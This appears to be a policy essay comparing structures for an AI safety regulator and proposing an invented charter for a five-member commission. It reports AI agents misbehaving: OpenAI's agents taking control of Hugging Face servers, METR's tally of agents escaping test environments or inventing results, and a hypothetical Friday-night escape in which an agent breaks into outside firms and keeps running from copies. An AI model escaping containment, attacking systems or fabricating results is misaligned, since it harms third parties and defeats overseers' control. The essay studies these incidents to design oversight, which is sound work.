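If developers can choose who certifies them, they have a reason to pick the most lenient body. The attorney general could withdraw that body's designation, but would first have to notice that it was lenient. The FRONTIER Act carries the same risk because the largest developers choose their verifiers. The Act does require the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and to revoke a verifier's licence if it loses its independence.

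The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November summary would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. New York's office would have more to do under the November summary than under the July version.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is part of the digital policy department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models and entrusts the work to the Office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission appoints the Office's head, who manages the staff within the Commission's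 hierarchy.

Two outside groups have a formal role. The European AI Board, with one representative from each member state, gives advice. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may be dangerous. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to. Specialists on the panel can therefore put a warning on record but do not control the response, and some supporters of staff authority want roughly the same arrangement at the DNFSB.

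Putting the Office inside the Commission let the EU use an existing enforcer instead of building a new agency. But the Office must also encourage AI development in Europe, which creates a conflict like the one at the Atomic Energy Commission. A commissioner who wants European AI companies to grow could be tempted to enforce the rules less strictly against them, and the Office's staff have no separate board to appeal to.

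### The five questions compared

The table gives each body's answers. "Not settled" means that the proposal had not answered the question when people last described it publicly.

| Body | Who appoints the head | Who decides | Who directs the staff | Who sees company information | Who audits the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRB (ended 2025) | Secretary of Homeland Security | Members, though their superiors chose the first case | Few staff of its own | Members, if companies agreed | The department's inspector general |
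| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary on rules and licences; Secretary on emergency orders | No provision | Verifiers, Under Secretary and Attorney General | No provision; GAO studies the verifiers |
| FINRA-style body (August 2026) | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| New York's AI office | Part of a department whose head the governor appoints | The department; the attorney general brings lawsuits | The department | State officials | State comptroller |
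| California's SB 813 (2025 text) | No head; attorney general designates private bodies | The private bodies | Each private body | The private bodies | Attorney general supervises them |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | European Commission | Head of the Office, under the Commission | The Office and experts it appoints | European Court of Auditors |

Of these bodies, only the CSRB had several members vote on the findings. In the department offices, one person can decide quickly and the public knows whom to blame, but no colleague has a right to see the evidence or force a vote. Courts, legislators, auditors or private verifiers have to provide the checks from outside. Most of them learn what the office knows only if the office tells them, so they could be in the same position as the NRC's commissioners under Gregory Jaczko.

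Staff have little protection in any of these designs. Unlike the NRC's 1980 plan, the FRONTIER Act gives employees no right to take a safety problem past the official in charge. An engineer who thought the Under Secretary was ignoring a dangerous model would therefore have to rely on general whistleblower law.

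## Which structure suits a regulator of AI safety

An AI regulator would have to stop dangerous systems, decide whether companies may release new models, write rules for the industry and investigate the causes of incidents. The chair, the members and the staff are each suited to only some of these tasks, so none of them should control all four.

### What is particular to AI

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes rules for AI modelled on those for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a model, a company would write a "national security case" explaining why the model was not a serious threat. It would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in the case. A government agency would coordinate the emergency response, investigate the cause and order companies to improve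 their safeguards. Nuclear plants already have to report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity.

AI differs from those fields in ways that affect how a regulator should work. Its capabilities change within months. Ortega thought that publicly available AI systems did not pose much danger as of March 2025. The Hugging Face breach happened sixteen months later and began in an internal test. Ortega's proposal covers only models that companies have released.

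Most researchers capable of evaluating the most advanced AI systems work for the labs that the regulator would oversee, according to Tech Policy Press. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the cost of a first-rate AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. Vinh Nguyen complained to Klonick and colleagues that the labs hire all the competent auditors and then ask why there are no credible outside ones.

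The companies also hold the evidence. After a refinery fire, investigators can examine the broken pipe, but after an AI incident they need the company's model, logs and training data. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) points out that outsiders currently see these only if the company agrees, usually under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. Even a company's board may know little. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) found that OpenAI's board relied for safety information on groups whose membership the chief executive controlled.

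Incidents can also cross borders, because an agent on the open internet can attack computers in any country. An American order binds an American company but cannot make a foreign hosting firm preserve its records. Foreign models are even harder to control. Thomas expects rules on these models to work better on businesses than on individuals, since a determined user can get around any block.

The table matches the four tasks to the people best placed to do them.

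| Task | How fast | Expertise | Secrecy | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent orders | Hours | Engineers on duty who can read a company's logs | High until the company fixes any security flaw | A chair with a short-lived power |
| Release decisions | About 30 days | Staff who can test models, and members who can question the tests | High, with some results classified | A majority of the members, using a staff finding they cannot edit |
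| General rules | Months | Engineering, law and knowledge of the industry | Low | A majority of the members |
| Investigation of causes | Hours to secure evidence, then weeks or months | Researchers who can rerun the model | Moderate, to protect company data | Staff with their own authority |

### Urgent orders after an incident

A board that waited until Monday to discuss a weekend attack by AI agents would probably be too late. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* reports that they carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, which is roughly how long Pennsylvania's governor took to announce a partial evacuation after the accident at Three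 Mile Island.

One person should therefore be able to give the first order. A single director could act as quickly as a chair, but a chair has colleagues who can see the evidence and end the order. Thomas reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the AI company Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and that informal negotiations later ended the restriction. If a board had ended it by a vote with written reasons, there would be a public record of why the government thought the danger had passed.

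Anthropic has drafted a bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A judge is more independent than a board member, because the president cannot dismiss judges. But the judge would have to learn the facts while an attack continued, probably with the company's experts opposing the department. It would be safer to let an order blocking the model take effect first and give the company a quick hearing afterwards.

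Fast orders also depend on fast reports and on the company being able to switch its system off. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July but did not realise that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. No arrangement of powers inside a regulator would have shortened that delay. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to build the means to shut down or slow their systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

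### Decisions on releasing a model

The United States does not require companies to get a licence before releasing a model, and an executive order rules out such a requirement, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Under Google's proposal, companies would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling the model in the United States.

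Thirty days is long enough for a board to vote. A majority vote suits this task because the evidence will often be uncertain, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would have to win over three members instead of one. The staff should run the tests and write the finding, and neither the chair nor a majority should be able to change it. The members would then decide whether the risk was acceptable and explain any disagreement with the staff. If the members missed the deadline, the model could go ahead only if the staff had found no catastrophic risk.

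Supporters of an industry-funded body disagree about who should sit on its board. Demis Hassabis wants independent technical experts, according to Claims Journal (2026). Thomas thinks members mainly need judgement and skill at questioning others, since the staff would do the technical work. Thomas has the better argument, because an expert's knowledge of particular models would soon be out of date. Still, at least one or two members should know enough to recognise a weak test.

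The regulator's tests are likely to be weak. Elham Tabassi told Klonick and colleagues that companies could run a published test privately and submit a model only when they knew it would pass. The staff should therefore keep some tests secret and require companies to hand over their earlier results. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would also certify a company's safety processes and monitoring, because a single test result may no longer hold once the model changes.

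Secrecy could also shift power inside the board. A regulator with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. Even METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose public ratings, confidential findings for the company and classified details for people with clearance. All five members would need that clearance. If only the chair had it, the others would vote on a summary the chair could shape, much as Gregory Jaczko shaped what reached his colleagues at the NRC.

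### General rules

A rule can bind a whole industry for years, and few rules have to be ready within days. Board members have time to argue and the public has time to comment, so a majority of the members should decide. The main danger is delay. After the Browns Ferry fire of 1975, the NRC took until 1980 to issue new fire safety rules. An AI rule that took five years might cover models no longer in use.

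The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites the slowness of federal rulemaking as a reason to have an industry body write the rules. But Thomas doubts that an industry body would hurry either, and expects it to write only the minimum unless the agency supervising it can demand a rule by a set date and write one itself if the body fails. A law could put similar pressure on a board by letting any two members demand a draft within 90 days. The members should also review each rule every two years, with the old version staying in force until a majority changes it.

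The companies have knowledge that the drafters need, but they also benefit from weak rules. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy oppose industry funding for work on the definitions of "safe" and "tested", and would have companies pay for shared testing equipment instead. That division is sensible. The staff could borrow engineers from the companies to explain how a system works, as long as the regulator's own employees write the draft.

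### Investigating causes

Once investigators have secured the evidence, they can take their time. METR has said that a full inquiry into an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months. Researchers would have to rerun the models, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for what encouraged the behaviour.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was much smaller. Its three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The writers Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, objected that everyone who had examined the incident had, as far as they knew, needed OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, as the NTSB can.

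Staff authority fits best in investigations, because an investigation might conclude that the board should never have approved the model or that the chair acted too late. The NTSB writes no safety rules, so its investigators do not have to judge their own agency. Ortega would have one body investigate and order improvements. A protected investigator inside the regulator is probably more practical at first, because two separate bodies, though better in principle, would compete for the same few experts.

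The investigators should study near-misses as well as disasters. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation and health care already do this. The investigators would have plenty of material, since in May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or inventing results.

### An example charter

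The following charter is an invented example for a commission of five members, including a chair, with an executive director who manages the staff. Other laws would require companies to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it and to be able to shut down their systems.

Clause 1 lets the chair order a company to suspend an AI system that is causing serious harm or is likely to do so within days. The order must be in writing and reach every member as soon as it reaches the company. It lapses after 72 hours unless a majority of the members in office ratify it, and they may vote in writing. A majority can also narrow the order, lift it early or issue one themselves if the chair does nothing. The chair cannot repeat a lapsed order without new evidence. Every order states that it is an emergency order, so nobody has to guess which powers the chair is using, as Jaczko's colleagues had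 to after Fukushima.

Under clause 2, incident reports, staff papers and any instruction to stop a piece of work go to all five members and the chair at the same time. Members can question any employee, and nobody may punish an employee for answering. But no member can assign work alone, and a note of any conversation about a pending case goes to all the members. This is meant to prevent the private search for allies that drew the DNFSB's staff into its members' feuds.

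Under clause 3, a majority of the members appoints a chief investigator for six years. The investigator chooses which incidents to study, directs the investigating staff and publishes the facts, leaving out classified material and anything that would help an attacker. The members decide what to recommend. They can dismiss the investigator only by a recorded vote, in which each member's reasons become public.

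Under clause 4, a majority of the board decides disputes over authority within two working days, or 24 hours in an emergency. Until the board votes, employees follow its latest written rule or, if there is none, the chair. After the vote, they follow the majority unless a court rules otherwise, and nobody may discipline them for doing so. An employee in the position of the CSB's finance official, who had to choose between a board order and the chair, would know which to follow.

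Clause 5 covers empty seats. Rules and release decisions need three members. If the chair's seat is empty, the executive director can issue the first 72-hour emergency order. If only two members remain, both must agree to extend an emergency order. If one or none remains, only a federal judge can extend it. Investigations continue throughout, and nobody can dismiss the chief investigator or the executive director until the board has a quorum again.

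Under Clause 6, the president appoints an inspector general with the Senate's consent. The chair does not supervise the inspector general or control the office's budget. If anyone at the agency refuses to hand over records, every member learns of it that day and a majority can release the records. The CSB's members had no such power when their chair withheld emails from Arthur Elkins.

### A Friday night under the charter

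In this invented incident, a company is testing an unreleased AI agent for its ability to find security flaws.

| Time | Event | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 10 pm | The agent escapes the test and enters the systems of a storage firm in Ohio and a software firm in the Netherlands | |
| Saturday, 1 am | The company notices odd traffic, but an engineer blames a human hacker | |
| 7 am | Engineers trace the traffic to their own agent, which starts the 24-hour reporting deadline | |
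| 9 am | The company stops the test and phones the regulator, whose duty officer alerts all five members | 2 |
| 11 am | The regulator's staff find that copies of the agent are still using the model from rented computers, and recommend suspending the model | 2 |
| Noon | The chair suspends the model and also the company's public product, until noon on Tuesday | 1 |
| 3 pm | A member asks a duty engineer about the public product and learns that the staff had not recommended suspending it | 2 |
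| 4 pm | The chief investigator asks for two engineers to copy the company's logs, but the chair wants them to keep working on containment | 3 |
| 6 pm | The members vote to give one engineer to each job | 4 |
| Sunday, noon | The members vote three to two to lift the order on the public product | 1 |
| Monday, noon | All five members extend the rest of the order for 30 days | 1 |
| Three weeks later | The chief investigator publishes a first report on the facts | 3 |

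The chair acts three hours after the phone call, without waiting for the other members. The other members can still correct the part of the order that went beyond the staff's advice, because one of them was able to ask an engineer about it. Under a single director, the company could have complained about the suspension of its public product, but nobody inside the agency could have forced a vote on it.

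A small dispute like the one over the engineers could last months at the CSB. It takes two hours here because everyone knows who decides. Both engineers keep working on containment until the vote, so some logs might be lost. The board could prevent that by adopting a rule in advance that at least one engineer always secures the evidence.

### Where the charter would still fail

Even this response might come too late. The chair's order goes out 14 hours after the escape, and the agents at Hugging Face took control of its servers in less than 13. If the company had taken as long as OpenAI to recognise its own agent, the regulator would not have heard about the escape that weekend. Victims may notice an attack before the developer does, so the FBI should have to pass their reports to the regulator. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI before OpenAI understood what had happened.

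Suspending the model stops the agent only while the agent depends on the company's computers. If the agent had copied the model to a server abroad, the suspension order would not stop it. The regulator would need help from the Dutch authorities and perhaps those of a third country, and should agree with them beforehand on whom to call and what evidence to save.

The charter also cannot stop the president from dismissing members. If the president wanted the model back in service, he could fire three members on Sunday, and the order would lapse on Tuesday if either of the remaining two refused to extend it. The chief investigator could still publish the facts, unless the courts extend the president's removal power to officials at that level.

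A united board could also do damage. Three members could dismiss the chief investigator and publish weak reasons, and the recorded vote would embarrass them only if Congress or the press took an interest. If the regulator's engineers needed the company's help to understand its logs, the company could still influence the investigators' conclusions, however independent the investigators were by law.

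### The case for a single director

The best argument for a single director is that, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a board may no longer provide much independence but still brings slow votes, vacancies and disputes. One director with a security clearance and a small staff could act without waiting for a vote and explain the decision to Congress within days. Courts could review the director's orders, and Congress could require the agency to send it every staff finding.

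Some supporters of much stricter regulation also prefer a single head. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would put a new Department of Artificial Intelligence under a secretary. The department could refuse to approve a model or order a company to disconnect one from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A later president who opposed the law could appoint a secretary who approved almost everything, and there would be no board members to object.

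The choice between a board and a single director should depend partly on how presidents behave and partly on the agency's work. If presidents routinely fire members who dissent, or leave most seats empty, a board adds little, and having a director makes it clearer who is in control. A director also suits an agency that mainly issues emergency orders, especially if judges can review them within days. A board is worth its delays if most of the work is disputed release decisions and members sometimes vote against the president's wishes without losing their seats.

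### The case for an industry-run body

Supporters of an industry-run body think it could solve the two hardest problems for a government agency: hiring experts and staying independent of the president. Congress is unlikely to let civil servants earn $1 million a year, but a private body could pay that. To keep the board independent of the president, Thomas would give members staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. Independent members would outnumber those from industry by two or three. A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so no single AI developer could threaten to withdraw its share.

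Two features of his plan weaken that independence. A candidate for an independent seat would need support from most of the industry members, who could therefore keep out a strong critic. A government agency would also have to approve every rule, and some courts have suggested that it must be able to edit the rules. A president could then put pressure on the body through that agency. Thomas would limit the agency's edits to certain subjects and let courts review them, which would help, but court review could take a long time.

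Giving a private body these powers may also be unlawful. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which opposes FINRA as well, argues that "the presidency can't be privatized". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks that writing rules, auditing, investigating and punishing raise different constitutional problems, so Congress should not hand them all to one private body. This is another reason to assign authority task by task, since a private organisation could develop tests and lend experts even if the courts would not let it punish anyone.

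Experience elsewhere gives the government model some support. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They judged that government-enforced standards would protect best against theft and misuse of AI but cost companies the most. They rated an industry-led certificate medium to low on both security and compliance. Thomas's scheme might do better, because it would be compulsory and the one they rated was voluntary.

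An industry-run body would be the better choice if a government agency offered the highest pay Congress allowed and still could not hire people able to run the tests. The industry body would also need courts to accept its powers and companies to report one another's violations. Its treatment of its own funders would be the clearest evidence of its independence. If it delayed a profitable release by one of its largest members and the company complied, the fear of industry control would be much less convincing.
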